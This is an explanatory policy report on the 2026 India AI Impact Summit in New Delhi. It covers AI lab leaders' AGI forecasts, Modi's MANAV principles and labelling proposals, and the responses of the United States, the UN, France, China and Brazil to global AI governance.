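Hassabis also expected AGI to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. At a roundtable with Modi that afternoon, recorded in Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary* (2026), he multiplied the two figures to get "100 times the impact". This is a slip, because on his figures only the rate of change would be 100 times as large, while the total impact would be ten times as large. Altman repeated the original comparison at the same roundtable, and neither man explained how it was derived.

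### How their forecasts had changed

In his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age", Altman wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days". Two to three thousand days from then would be between early 2030 and late 2032, so in New Delhi he was forecasting it at least two years sooner.

Amodei's timeline had hardly changed, but his definition of the AI he expected had become less demanding. His October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" said that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 and described it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. After the Paris summit in February 2025, he named 2026 or 2027 as possible and 2030 as almost certainly the latest date. He used the phrase "a country of geniuses in a data center" both times and again in New Delhi, but there he described the geniuses as "more capable than most humans at most things". He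 may have simplified the definition for a short speech, since "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay he had published only weeks earlier, kept the stricter one and said that such AI could be as little as one or two years away.

Hassabis's forecast had changed the least. On 18 February he gave a range of five to eight years, or 2031 to 2034. Digital Watch gives his earlier forecast as five to ten years. If he made it in early 2025, it covered 2030 to 2035, so the new range falls within the old one.

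### What they asked governments to do

According to the transcript, Altman said the world "may need something like the IAEA" to coordinate on AI internationally, and that this body should be able to respond rapidly as circumstances change. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. Altman also said that regulation and safeguards were urgently needed.

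He did not say what powers the body would have. In 2023, he and two colleagues at OpenAI had published a more detailed version of the idea, in which an international authority could inspect the most powerful AI systems, require audits and restrict their deployment. In New Delhi he mentioned only coordination and rapid response, which is closer to the incident centre that Mathias Cormann of the OECD proposed the next day than to a nuclear inspectorate. Nuclear inspection would also be hard to adapt to AI. Inspectors can weigh uranium and visit reactors, but someone can copy an AI model onto ordinary disks, so AI inspectors would probably have to track chips and data centres. They would need the consent of the United States, whose delegation rejected global governance of AI the following day.

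Much of Altman's speech was about spreading power rather than supervising it. He said that concentrating AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin", and that sharing control means accepting that some things will go wrong in order to avoid one catastrophic failure, permanent totalitarian rule. This is a good argument against a monopoly on AI, but it works less well for another danger he raised, that freely available biology models could help people create new pathogens, because one user among many might cause a catastrophe. His answer was "societal resilience", meaning that society as a whole prepares its defences, but he did not say who should pay for it or lead it. He also thought that people would probably need superintelligence to help design the new ways of governing it, which would mean that the rules came after the technology.

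Hassabis asked for scientific work on what AI systems can do, along with guardrails and monitoring, and wanted philosophers, artists and social scientists to join the debate. On the 18th he had called for international cooperation on biological and cyber risks. In a BBC interview at the summit, he said research on the threats from AI needed "to be done urgently" and asked for "smart regulation" of the real risks, according to Bernama's *GOOGLE'S AI BOSS CALLS FOR MORE RESEARCH ON THREATS POSED BY AI* (2026). He did not say which rules he meant. In April 2025 he had said at a TIME event that regulation was not much use if only one small part of the world had it.

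Amodei made the most modest requests, although he listed the autonomous behaviour of AI models first among his worries. He offered to work with India on testing models for safety and security risks, as the national AI institutes do. He also wanted to share data on how AI affects jobs, partly through the usage pledge Anthropic had signed, and to bring economists, labour leaders and officials together to plan for disruption. He did not call for a law or an international agency. India could start on all of this without waiting for other countries, but none of it would restrain a lab about to release a dangerous model.

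### Pichai and Mensch on access and power

Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, which owns Hassabis's lab, did not mention AGI in his prepared speech. Pichai (2026), in *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI*, predicted "hyperprogress" that could help poorer economies skip stages of development, but said this was not guaranteed. His main worry was that the digital divide might become an "AI divide", and he proposed computing infrastructure, internet connections and training to prevent it. He accepted that governments should set "important rules of the road", and also wanted them to use AI in public services. His speech matched the summit's official agenda more closely than the other lab heads' speeches did.

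Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral AI, was more concerned about who would own the technology. He said on the 19th that "we don't want to be in a world where three or four enormous companies" control how AI is made and used, according to European Business Magazine's *What Happened at the AI Summit in Delhi?* At the roundtable he warned that such concentration could lead to excessive prices and an "extractive economy". He proposed open-source models, free of outside control, as the remedy.

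The next day, Le Monde and the radio station France Inter asked Mensch about Altman's proposed agency and Amodei's essay on dangers such as biological weapons. "These are mostly distraction tactics," he replied, as quoted in *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*. He thought the real risk in the near future was AI's massive influence on people. Fortune reported that he had earlier called the fascination with AI overtaking humans "very religious".

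Mensch is right that talk of superintelligence can draw attention away from market power. But Altman and Amodei also raised present-day problems in New Delhi, with Altman warning about concentrated power and Amodei about jobs. A risk can also be real even if a company has an interest in discussing it, and the evidence on cyberattacks in the scientific report Yoshua Bengio presented that week did not come from the heads of the labs.

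### Nilekani's doubts, and the commercial motive

Nandan Nilekani, the Infosys co-founder who led the creation of Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, raised a more practical objection. In a discussion with Amodei on the 19th, he said that getting a technology to a billion people was "a different ballgame" from building it and required institutions, negotiation and trust (Digital Watch, *Fireside Conversation*, 2026). His example was an AI service for farmers, which took nine months to set up safely in the Indian state of Maharashtra and three months in Ethiopia, where the team could reuse what it had learned.

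Amodei largely agreed. He said that AI's economic impact could be much greater even if the technology stopped improving that day, because companies take time to adopt it. He still wondered whether India's economy might grow by 20 or 25% a year with AI, though he admitted that this "sounds absurd". Nilekani, who had built systems for a billion people, replied, "If I get 10, I'll be happy." An economy doubles in just over three years at 25% annual growth, and in a little over seven years at 10%.

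The speakers also had commercial reasons to predict rapid progress. Frontier labs spend heavily before they make a profit, and investors are more willing to fund them if they think superintelligence is near. Customers may also sign up sooner if they fear being left behind. The New Delhi keynotes were partly sales pitches. Altman praised the growth of OpenAI's coding tool in India, Amodei announced an office in Bengaluru and a partnership with Infosys, and Hassabis promoted Google's work with the Indian conglomerate Reliance. OpenAI and Anthropic are also fierce rivals. *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (Jett and Perlo, 2026) reported that Altman and Amodei refused to hold hands when Modi lined up the company heads for a photograph.

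Mensch's doubts were good for business too. Mistral sells models to companies and governments that want to depend less on large American companies, and at the summit he presented open-source AI as the foundation of national digital autonomy, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Mistral’s Mensch Pitches Open-Source AI as Key to Digital Sovereignty*. Hassabis has warned against using AGI as a marketing term, heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports, though he too has products to sell. These motives are a reason to discount confident language from all of them, but the best evidence of who is right is what AI has done since.

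### How the forecasts looked in December 2026

Events in the months after the summit supported predictions of rapid progress, at least in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's Claude model, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reported. Computers have checked both proofs.

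These results partly meet Altman's definition of superintelligence, because AI helped to solve problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. They also fit Amodei's description of agents that coordinate at superhuman speed. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they did about a century of continuous work in less than four days. But Alpöge guided Claude for much of its work on the Riemann hypothesis, and a proof is little evidence of whether AI could run a major company.

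The proofs would probably not meet Hassabis's standard for AGI. In the remarks reported by heise online, he said that solving an existing conjecture was not enough and that AGI would have to come up with groundbreaking conjectures of its own. He nevertheless sounded confident in a conversation that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) published in June, where he said that people would look back on this period as "the foothills of the singularity", meaning the approach to a time when AI transforms the world beyond recognition.

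Outside forecasters were much more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of predicting events, said 2047.

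That is about two decades later than the lab leaders' dates, but some of the gap comes from the question. It covered "every occupation", so the date depends on the last occupation in which AI meets the standard, whereas Amodei spoke of "most things". Beating a 90th-percentile professional is also harder than beating most people. However, the panel's dates exclude the possibility that the milestone never arrives this century, and including it would widen the gap.

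The institute polled the panel in April and May, before the autumn's proofs, so its members might give earlier dates now, though they would have reason not to move them far. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check every step of a proof, while nobody can check as quickly whether a model has handled a custody dispute or a company merger well. Amodei estimated that his original milestone, AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could come as early as 2026. Near the end of that year, AI had come close to that standard in mathematics but had not shown it across most fields.

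## What rules for AI did Modi propose, and how did other governments answer?

In his opening speech on 19 February, Modi proposed five principles for AI under the acronym MANAV, a Hindi word for "human", and called for global standards on labelling AI-generated content. The principles are too general to apply without further rules. His labelling proposals were more specific, and India had just written similar requirements into law. Other governments agreed with parts of his proposals but disagreed about who should make the rules. The United States rejected global governance of AI, while the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted the UN at its centre. France promoted common rules and a social media ban for under-15s, and China promoted its own governance initiative. The New Delhi Declaration does not mention MANAV.

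### What the five letters stand for

The official English version, PMINDIA's *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), has only a line on each letter.

| Letter | Principle | Modi's explanation | What he left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | Moral and ethical systems | AI must follow ethical guidelines | Whose guidelines |
| A | Accountable governance | Transparent rules and robust oversight | Which body would oversee companies, and with what powers |
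| N | National sovereignty | Data belongs to those who generate it | Whether that means people, companies or states |
| A | Accessible and inclusive | AI must be a "multiplier", not a monopoly | How to stop a few companies from dominating |
| V | Valid and legitimate | AI must be lawful and verifiable | Whose law applies when a model crosses borders, and what someone would verify |

The Press Information Bureau called MANAV a roadmap, but the speech contains no steps, dates or responsible institution.

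The sovereignty principle is the most contentious, and its meaning varies between versions. Modi spoke mainly in Hindi, and the original wording in narendramodi.in's *PM Modi outlines the M.A.N.A.V. vision for AI* (2026) means roughly "whoever's data it is, the right is theirs". In the English version, the right belongs to whoever generates the data. Three days later, in an article for The Jerusalem Post, Modi explained the same principle as "respect for national rights over data".

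These versions could lead to very different rules. Suppose a foreign company wants to train a model on chest scans from an Indian hospital. The Hindi wording would seem to give the patients the right to refuse. The English wording could let the hospital claim that right, because it produced the scans. The wording in the article could let the Indian government decide for all of them, which could protect the scans from the foreign company without giving the patients any control over them.

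Modi was a little more concrete at the leaders' plenary later that day. According to PMINDIA's *PM's remarks in Leaders' Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit*, he made three suggestions for the ethical use of AI:

- a trusted global framework for training data that respects "data sovereignty", since a model trained on bad data gives bad answers;
- a "glass-box approach", in which AI platforms keep their safety rules where others can see and verify them;
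- clear human values and guidance for AI systems.

The glass-box idea is the easiest to turn into a rule. Companies had already promised in Seoul to publish their safety frameworks, so Modi was asking for something some of them already did. Checking whether a model follows its published rules would go further, because outsiders would need access to the model. The company pledges that Vaishnaw announced the same day do not require such access.

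Modi illustrated the need for human values with the "paperclip problem", a thought experiment from the debate about superintelligence. In it, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up the world's resources making them. Researchers do not yet know how to give an AI system the right values, and Modi did not propose any work on the problem.

### Labels, watermarks and open code

Modi's call for global standards was mainly about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. He wanted digital content to carry "authenticity labels", like the nutrition labels on food, so that people could tell what was real and what was AI-generated. He also asked for watermarking and clear standards for identifying sources.

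A provenance label is a record attached to a file. In Content Credentials, the most widely supported system, a camera or editing program records how it made or changed an image and adds a cryptographic signature. Anyone with suitable software can then check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. But a screenshot does not include the record, and many apps remove it when someone uploads a picture. A missing label therefore proves little, especially as most genuine photographs have none. Even a valid label shows only where a file came from. For example, a camera can sign a photograph of a fake image on a screen.

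A watermark is a pattern hidden in the content. An image generator can alter pixels too slightly for people to notice, while a language model can favour certain words according to a secret key. Someone with the key can test whether the pattern appears more often than chance would explain. A good watermark often survives compression or cropping, but paraphrasing or translating a text can destroy it, and a short message may contain too few words for a reliable test. The best argument for a shared standard is that each AI company tends to have its own watermark and detector, and a small news site cannot check every picture with a different tool for each company.

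The comparison with food therefore overstates what labels can do. An inspector can find a food manufacturer that leaves off its labels, but a person who wants to deceive voters can use a tool that adds no label and post the result anonymously. Labels are more useful for helping honest publishers prove their material is genuine than for catching dishonest ones.

Modi also argued that AI should be a "Global Common Good", and criticised countries and companies that treat it as a "strategic asset" and develop it confidentially. If developers shared their code, he said, "millions of young minds" could make it safer and better. This argument is less convincing for AI models than for ordinary software, where a volunteer can read the code and fix a mistake. A model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which nobody can read in the same way. Outside researchers can still test an open model more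 freely than a closed one, but if they find something dangerous, the developer can't recall the model.

Open models also make watermarking harder to enforce. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can disable the separate code that adds a watermark. Users of the open image generator Stable Diffusion, for instance, could switch off its original watermark by disabling a single line of code. Modi asked for both openness and watermarks without addressing this conflict.

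### What India already required at home

India's AI Governance Guidelines, published in November 2025, rely on voluntary measures and existing laws, to be amended where gaps appear, rather than on a new AI law. Their seven principles are trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; systems that are "understandable by design"; and safety, resilience and sustainability. These roughly match most of MANAV, except national sovereignty. MANAV does not include "innovation over restraint", but Modi expressed the same preference when he said that India sees "fortune" in AI rather than fear.

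For oversight, the guidelines recommend that a group of ministries and regulators coordinate policy, advised by an expert committee and the AI Safety Institute. This arrangement would be much weaker than a dedicated regulator that could fine a developer or block a model. Krishnan (2026) reported for DW in *India's AI governance push takes center stage at summit* that India was still working out how to enforce responsible AI at home.

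India's main data law is the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. It gives people the right to see, correct and erase their personal data but does not give them ownership of it, and it allows the government to exempt its own agencies. Its main duties for companies had not yet taken effect when Modi spoke.

India had gone furthest in regulating synthetic media. On 10 February 2026 the IT ministry amended its rules for online platforms, and the changes took effect on 20 February, the day after Modi's speech. They cover audio, images and video that could pass for real people or events. Services that generate such material must label it clearly and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, use technical tools to check the answer and label synthetic content. A platform that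 knowingly ignores these duties risks losing its protection from liability for what users post.

These rules are far more definite than anything in MANAV, but they have the weaknesses of the techniques they depend on. The phrase "where technically feasible" leaves room for argument about what a service must do, and a user who wants to deceive people can lie in the declaration. The rules also don't cover text, which Modi included in his call for watermarking. The same amendment cut the time platforms have to remove unlawful content after a court or government order from 36 hours to three. That could stop a harmful deepfake from spreading, but it leaves platforms little time to question an order against satire or legitimate reporting.

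For children, Modi asked only that AI be "child-safe and family-guided", like a carefully chosen school syllabus. He did not mention an age limit or any duty for companies. The Indian government was considering online restrictions for children at the time, according to *India AI summit* (Kapoor, 2026).

### The American answer

Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, disagreed most sharply with the idea of global rules. On 20 February he argued that AI governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people. He thought that rules focused on speculative risks protect established companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He also warned that central control in the name of safety could make tyranny more likely, and said the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance kept up "a general atmosphere of fear".

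Kratsios wanted rules for particular sectors and uses, and a national framework in the United States to protect children, workers and intellectual property. He also announced an industry-led initiative on standards for AI agents. Washington therefore objected mainly to governments or the UN setting standards for everyone, not to common standards as such. This leaves some room for a technical standard on watermarks, but probably not for an international body that enforces one. Deepfakes would be hard to control with purely local rules, since a video made in one country can influence an election in another within hours.

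Much of Kratsios's speech was an offer to countries that want "sovereign AI", meaning AI capacity they control themselves. He defined real sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people". He called full self-sufficiency unrealistic for any country and advised governments to adopt the best available components now, while their own companies develop alternatives. He said American firms could build the infrastructure and the countries would own it.

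He announced several programmes to support this:

- The National Champions Initiative would fit partner countries' own AI companies into the American "stack", the set of chips, data centres, models and applications that make up an AI system.
- Several American agencies, including the Export-Import Bank and the International Development Finance Corporation, along with a new World Bank fund, would help developing countries pay for American AI.
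- A Tech Prosperity Corps, part of the Peace Corps, would send volunteers with technical skills to help put AI to work in public services.

Kratsios gave no budget for any of them, but he had identified two real obstacles for poorer countries, finance and technical skill. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* also found that many panellists accepted that foundation models, the large general models that other applications run on, are hard to build without enough scale. They preferred to focus on specific national needs, such as local languages.

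The weakness of the offer is that a country can own a data centre and still depend on the United States for the next generation of chips. Kratsios gave an example when he praised Trump for repealing a Biden-era export framework that had placed India in "a supposed second tier". India had no vote when its access to American chips was limited or when the limits were lifted. Open models reduce this dependence, because a country can keep running a copy it already has, but it still needs hardware.

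India still moved closer to Washington that day by joining Pax Silica, an American-led pact on technology supply chains. At the ministers' plenary, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that sovereignty did not mean acting alone and that countries needed more options than a choice "between a hegemon and a hyperscaler" (a company that runs very large data centres), according to Digital Watch's *Global Vision for AI Impact and Governance Morning Session Part 2* (2026).

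### What Guterres wanted from the UN

Guterres and Macron spoke before Modi at the opening ceremony, so their speeches were not replies to MANAV. The UN's website lists Guterres's speech, *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, under 18 February, but the ceremony took place on the 19th.

Guterres said the future of AI could not be decided by a few countries or "left to the whims of a few billionaires". He wanted guardrails that preserve human agency, oversight and accountability, which is close to the first two principles of MANAV. Unlike Modi, he named institutions to do this work. A newly appointed scientific panel of 40 experts would supply shared evidence, and the Global Dialogue would meet in Geneva in July to discuss human rights, misuse and common safety measures. Brazil's president, Lula, also wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance.

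The panel can advise and the dialogue can bring governments together, but neither can license a model or punish a company, so Kratsios's warnings about centralised control overstate their power. A more realistic worry is that the dialogue will achieve little, because the United States, which has the leading AI companies, is hostile to it.

Guterres also asked for a Global Fund on AI to help developing countries pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. The target was $3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. That is true only of companies with revenues above $300 billion. The request was small compared with the nearly $700 billion that, according to Kratsios, four American companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. Split equally among 100 countries, the fund would give each $30 million, which could pay for skills training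 and some shared computing time but not for a frontier model. Guterres did not name any donors in New Delhi.

A country could in principle use both the American and UN offers, for example by training officials with UN money and buying servers with an American loan. But the American programmes are tied to American technology, while a UN fund could let a government choose its suppliers.

### France, China and the other ministers

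Macron said France was determined to "continue to shape the rules of the game" on AI with allies such as India, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026). He rejected the idea that Europe was "blindly focused on regulation", called it a safe place for innovation and investment, and predicted that "safe spaces win in the long run". He offered no evidence for this, and investors could reasonably doubt it given how far American companies were ahead.

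Macron's position on sovereignty was close to Modi's. He said no country had to be only a market where foreign companies sell models and "download their citizens' data". In his account, India had chosen small, task-specific models that can run on a phone, while Europe had invested in large ones such as Mistral's, and both had chosen independence. Unlike Kratsios, he saw a country's own models as now central to its sovereignty, but he accepted cooperation with American developers if it respected that independence.

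Macron's most specific proposal concerned children. France was preparing to ban social networks for under-15s, and he said Greece and Spain were part of the same effort. He then told Modi, "you will join this club." Modi's speech contained no such commitment. Norway's minister, Karianne Tung, also announced a proposed age limit of 15 for social media, according to Digital Watch's record of the ministers' plenary. These limits are much clearer than Modi's "family-guided" AI, but they apply to social media, so a 13-year-old barred from opening an account might still talk to an AI chatbot for hours.

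According to The Tribune's *Shared ambition of reliable, open, safe AI*, Macron also said that France and India both believed in open models. Speaking at Bharat Innovates, an event after the summit, he warned of a growing temptation to close AI models and use them as a "power tool".

China's position is less well documented. Chen Jiachang, a vice-minister of science and technology, led its delegation. The best account is from I-AIIG (2026), an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, which credits the science ministry. According to the institute, Chen presented President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, promised support for AI in the Global South and called on countries to carry out a UN resolution on building AI capacity. But Digital Watch's machine-generated summary lists Chen as someone who "did not speak". The Chinese account is more likely to be right, since the summary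 gets Chen's name wrong, but no transcript of the remarks has been found.

CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, describes China's model as "multi-polar" governance that respects national sovereignty and promotes AI in industry on a massive scale. It presents the Indian and Chinese approaches as an alternative to "Western-centric ethics". This exaggerates their agreement, because Modi put ethics first in MANAV and praised India's democracy. The two countries did share an interest in sovereignty and in help for developing countries. China also had some influence on the summit's documents through Liang Zheng of I-AIIG, who took part in several rounds of preparatory talks and made detailed recommendations on the final texts.

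China's emphasis on the UN seems closer to Guterres's position than to Kratsios's. However, China also wants a new international organisation for AI cooperation, and it might have more influence in a body it founded than in one where every country starts on the same terms.

### How much of MANAV reached the declaration?

At his closing press conference, Vaishnaw said participants from around the world had widely accepted Modi's vision, according to Digital Watch's *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The text that leaders endorsed, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, contains only a few phrases related to that vision, though some leaders may well have praised it.

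| Modi's proposal | Closest passage in the declaration |
|---|---|
| Ethical guidelines | None |
| Transparent rules and robust oversight | "Appropriate policy frameworks" that enable innovation |
| National sovereignty over data | "Respecting national sovereignty", with no mention of data |
| Accessible and inclusive AI | More affordable access to AI resources |
| Lawful and verifiable AI | Respect for national laws, in the description of the charter on access |
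| Open code | Open-source applications, "where appropriate" |
| Authenticity labels and watermarks | None |
| Protection of children | None |

The declaration discusses only one of Modi's principles, access, at any length. It never uses the word "data", although Modi based his principle on sovereignty on data.

The few ideas the declaration shares with MANAV more likely come from India's earlier plans for the summit than from MANAV itself, because the declaration's wording was almost final by 10 February, nine days before Modi announced the acronym. The missing proposals don't show that governments rejected MANAV, because no known draft put it to them. India could have raised labels or child protection in the working groups months earlier, but it is unclear whether it tried.

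As of December 2026, no known international standard drew on MANAV. Governments were already writing their own labeling rules before Modi's speech. China has required visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 includes a duty to mark such content in a form that machines can detect. Any common standard would have to work with these laws as well as India's, and companies that sell in all three markets have good reason to want one.

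## Did the summit bring the Global South together, and why did Brazil's agenda lose out?

The New Delhi summit put many of the developing countries' concerns on the agenda, but their governments left without a joint demand or a new coalition. Brazil had brought the fullest programme for such a coalition. Its president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, wanted governments to regulate large technology firms, defend human rights and protect creative work, with the UN at the centre of global rules. None of this reached the declaration, which Brazil endorsed anyway. The day after Lula spoke, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact on technology supply chains. AI came up again at the BRICS summit India hosted in September 2026, but mainly as a field for technical and business cooperation.

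### What developing countries could have sought together

A country that buys AI alone has little bargaining power. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, supply the chips, cloud services and leading models, and a company that dislikes one government's terms can build its data centre in a neighbouring country. Several large countries acting together could do better, for example by buying computing power jointly or by adopting the same minimum rules for large platforms, so that none of them lost investment by adopting them first.

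At a press conference on 22 February, Lula, a former trade union leader, said that a small country that negotiates alone with a superpower will lose, just as a worker who negotiates alone with a company will. Planalto, the Brazilian president's office, published his remarks in *President Lula’s press statement and press conference in New Delhi*.

| Possible joint aim | What came out of New Delhi |
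|---|---|
| Shared computing power | A voluntary charter on access to AI resources, and a UN request for a $3 billion fund with no named donors |
| Rules for large platforms | None |
| A stronger role for the UN | None; the declaration does not mention the UN |
| Joint bargaining with suppliers | None; countries made separate deals |
| Payment for data, or transfer of technology | None |

One reason for this poor result is that many of these governments were competing for the same investment. At the leaders' plenary, Kazakhstan advertised low-cost computing power to foreign partners and Bhutan promoted its hydropower, according to Digital Watch. *Global AI Governance*, an assessment by the Brazilian digital rights group Data Privacy Brasil, points out that India had created large tax incentives for data centres.

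Brazil was also competing for data centres. *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* (Dias, 2026) reports that after his speech, Lula met Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, and described his government's plan to attract them. The meeting ended with a promise to "deepen the partnership". Dias adds that Brazilian public bodies had spent more than $200 million on Google products in about three and a half years. A government can seek a company's investment and regulate it at the same time, but this is harder when neighbouring countries offer the company easier terms.

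### What Lula proposed

Lula spoke at the plenary on 19 February, directly after Modi. He warned that technology was advancing rapidly "while multilateralism is dangerously retreating", as ANBA's *Brazil’s Lula calls for UN-led AI governance* translates it. He compared AI to aviation, nuclear energy and genetic engineering, which can all do great good or great harm. He listed harms including autonomous weapons, election disinformation, child sexual abuse material, violence against women and insecure work.

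Lula mainly argued that computing capacity and capital are concentrated in a few countries and companies, and that a handful of conglomerates take the data that other countries' citizens, firms and public bodies produce without creating equivalent income there. Control of algorithms and infrastructure by a few, he said, "is not innovation but domination", as translated in Lokmat Times' *President Lula highlights need for balanced AI Governance at India Summit* (2026). Cheaper access to AI models will do little for the 2.6 billion people who, he pointed out, are still offline, or for the estimated 660 million who will have no electricity in 2030.

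Lula wanted rules for the large platforms because, in his view, their business model depends on exploiting personal data and promoting sensational content that makes politics more extreme. He linked such rules to human rights, reliable public information and the protection of creative industries. His speech did not explain how to protect creative work, but an AI bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 would make developers pay for copyrighted works they use in training. The lower house was still considering the bill when he spoke.

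Lula looked to the UN for global rules. He spoke favourably of the Global Partnership on AI and of China's plan for an international AI organisation, in which he said Brazil had taken part, but insisted that neither could replace a body that includes every country. The UN would give small countries a formal voice that they lack in company boardrooms and clubs of rich states. It is much weaker at enforcement, as Lula knows. Three days later he told reporters that the UN "can produce excellent diagnoses, but it lacks the remedy". He was talking about wars and the Security Council, but the description also fits the UN's new scientific panel on AI.

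### How the programme fared, step by step

Brazil had reason to expect India's support for its main demand, that the UN lead in writing global AI rules. The BRICS leaders, including India's, signed a statement calling for this in July 2025, at a meeting in Rio de Janeiro chaired by Brazil. In September, at a meeting chaired by India, the group's foreign ministers called for AI governance "under the United Nations", according to SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025). The joint statement from that meeting, BRICS (2025), also reaffirmed the ministers' commitment to carrying out the Rio text. Data Privacy Brasil's *What to expect from the India AI Impact Summit* predicted "some convergence" between the two countries, though it warned that outsiders had few chances to influence the declaration.

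Brazil then co-chaired the working group on security with Japan during the preparations. Data Privacy Brasil complains that the declaration does not acknowledge this group's results. This seems mistaken, because the group was presumably the one on safe and trusted AI, and the declaration recognises both the Trusted AI Commons and its guidance note. But those are testing tools and advice, which do nothing to advance Brazil's aims for the UN or the large platforms.

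Lula's speech came too late to change the declaration, whose wording had been almost settled since 10 February. The text calls for "further international cooperation and multistakeholder engagement" without mentioning the UN or multilateralism.

The last step is the least certain because it rests on one account. James Görgen, a Brazilian public policy specialist, reports in *AI*, an essay CircleID published just after the summit, that Lula was reluctant to sign because the text left out the UN and multilateralism, and that Brazil endorsed it at the last minute. Görgen does not say how he knows this, and Dias, who repeats the report, credits it to him. The account does fit everything Lula said in public.

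### Why Brazil signed anyway

No public explanation from the Brazilian government has come to light for why it accepted the declaration, but the timing suggests that rejecting the host's text would have been awkward. India published it on 21 February, the same day that Lula and Modi were signing agreements during Lula's state visit. These covered critical minerals (the metals needed for chips, batteries and magnets), health and a digital partnership that includes work on language models. The two leaders also agreed to aim for $20 billion in annual trade by 2030, up from $15.5 billion.

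Lula's own account of the visit supports this. "I came here to discuss convergence between Brazil and India," he said on the 22nd. He added that he and Modi had avoided anything controversial, and that he had not gone into detail about Modi's agreement with the United States, probably meaning the India-US trade deal. Lula had argued for collective bargaining that same morning, but he evidently did not think it was his place to press India on how it negotiated.

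Brazil also had little to lose by signing. The declaration doesn't oblige it to do anything and doesn't reject a role for the UN. If Brazil had refused, it would have been missing from a list that included the United States, China and the EU, and the wording would have stayed the same. But a refusal might have drawn attention to the omission, just as the American and British refusals drew attention in Paris.

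### Why India did not press for a UN role

The American delegation arrived in New Delhi opposed to global governance of AI, so it would probably not have signed a text with a sentence putting the UN in charge. India wanted as many signatories as possible, and it needed the American signature most. No known document shows that India left out the UN for this reason, but this is the simplest explanation for why it supported UN leadership in September and dropped the idea by February.

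India and Brazil also want different things from large technology firms. Rafael Zanatta, director of Data Privacy Brasil, told Dias that Modi had spent a year speeding up an industrial policy covering minerals, chips, data centres and training that was "very much aligned with what the US wants". In this approach, foreign technology companies provide the infrastructure, and Indian firms build new services on it. Brazil courts the same companies but puts more emphasis on regulating them.

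The two approaches are compatible in principle. Data Privacy Brasil's *AI Summit* argues that predictable laws can support investment, and notes that Modi also wanted data sovereignty. A joint Indian and Brazilian proposal on data would therefore have been plausible, but there is no sign that either government made one.

### How much did Brazil lose?

Besides the missing reference to the UN, Görgen criticises the declaration for omitting technology transfer, market concentration and compulsory licensing, in which a government makes a company license its model to others. He also objects to the word "multistakeholder", which means that companies and civil society groups take part in governance alongside states. In a multilateral system, by contrast, states make the decisions and are formally equal. He cites ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, where he thinks companies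 gradually took control and civil society was left with a token role. He expects the problem to be worse in AI because only a few participants can afford to build the technology.

This is a reasonable concern, but CircleID overstates the case in saying that the declaration strips the UN of central responsibility for AI. A short, non-binding text cannot do that, and although Brazil's favoured UN route stalled at the summit, it made progress in New York that month. On 12 February, a week before Lula spoke, the General Assembly approved the 40 members of its scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the South Centre. In March the panel elected Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

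The South Centre is also much more positive about the summit. It argues that the declaration identifies the Global South's priorities, which governments can now refine at the UN, and that the summit was clearly linked to the UN process. Several speeches made that link clear, but the declaration did not.

At a webinar described in Inter-American Dialogue's *AI in the Global South*, Brazilian officials spoke more warmly of the summit than its critics did. Beatriz Vasconcellos, who works on digital transformation in the president's office, said the summit had highlighted AI's geopolitical importance. She divided AI sovereignty into control over data, operations, technology and governance. This division is useful because a country can have one kind of control without the others. It might store its health records at home but depend on a foreign company for the model that processes them.

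Luanna Roncaratti, a digital government official, pointed to Brazil's roughly 30 cooperation agreements with other governments and institutions. Both officials focused on how governments can use AI and work together, and neither is reported to have discussed the declaration's omission of the UN. They had little reason to criticise a text that their president had just endorsed. Even at this friendly event, a third speaker, Robyn Scott of Apolitical, a company that trains public servants, called cooperation within the Global South a largely untapped opportunity.

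### Pax Silica

The US State Department leads Pax Silica, which aims to secure the whole AI supply chain among partner countries, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and transport. The Asia Group says it is meant to reduce dependence on Chinese supply chains. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, says the pact "is not about China, but about America". Both can be true, because China dominates the processing of many critical minerals, so any American effort to diversify supply will mostly mean buying less from China.

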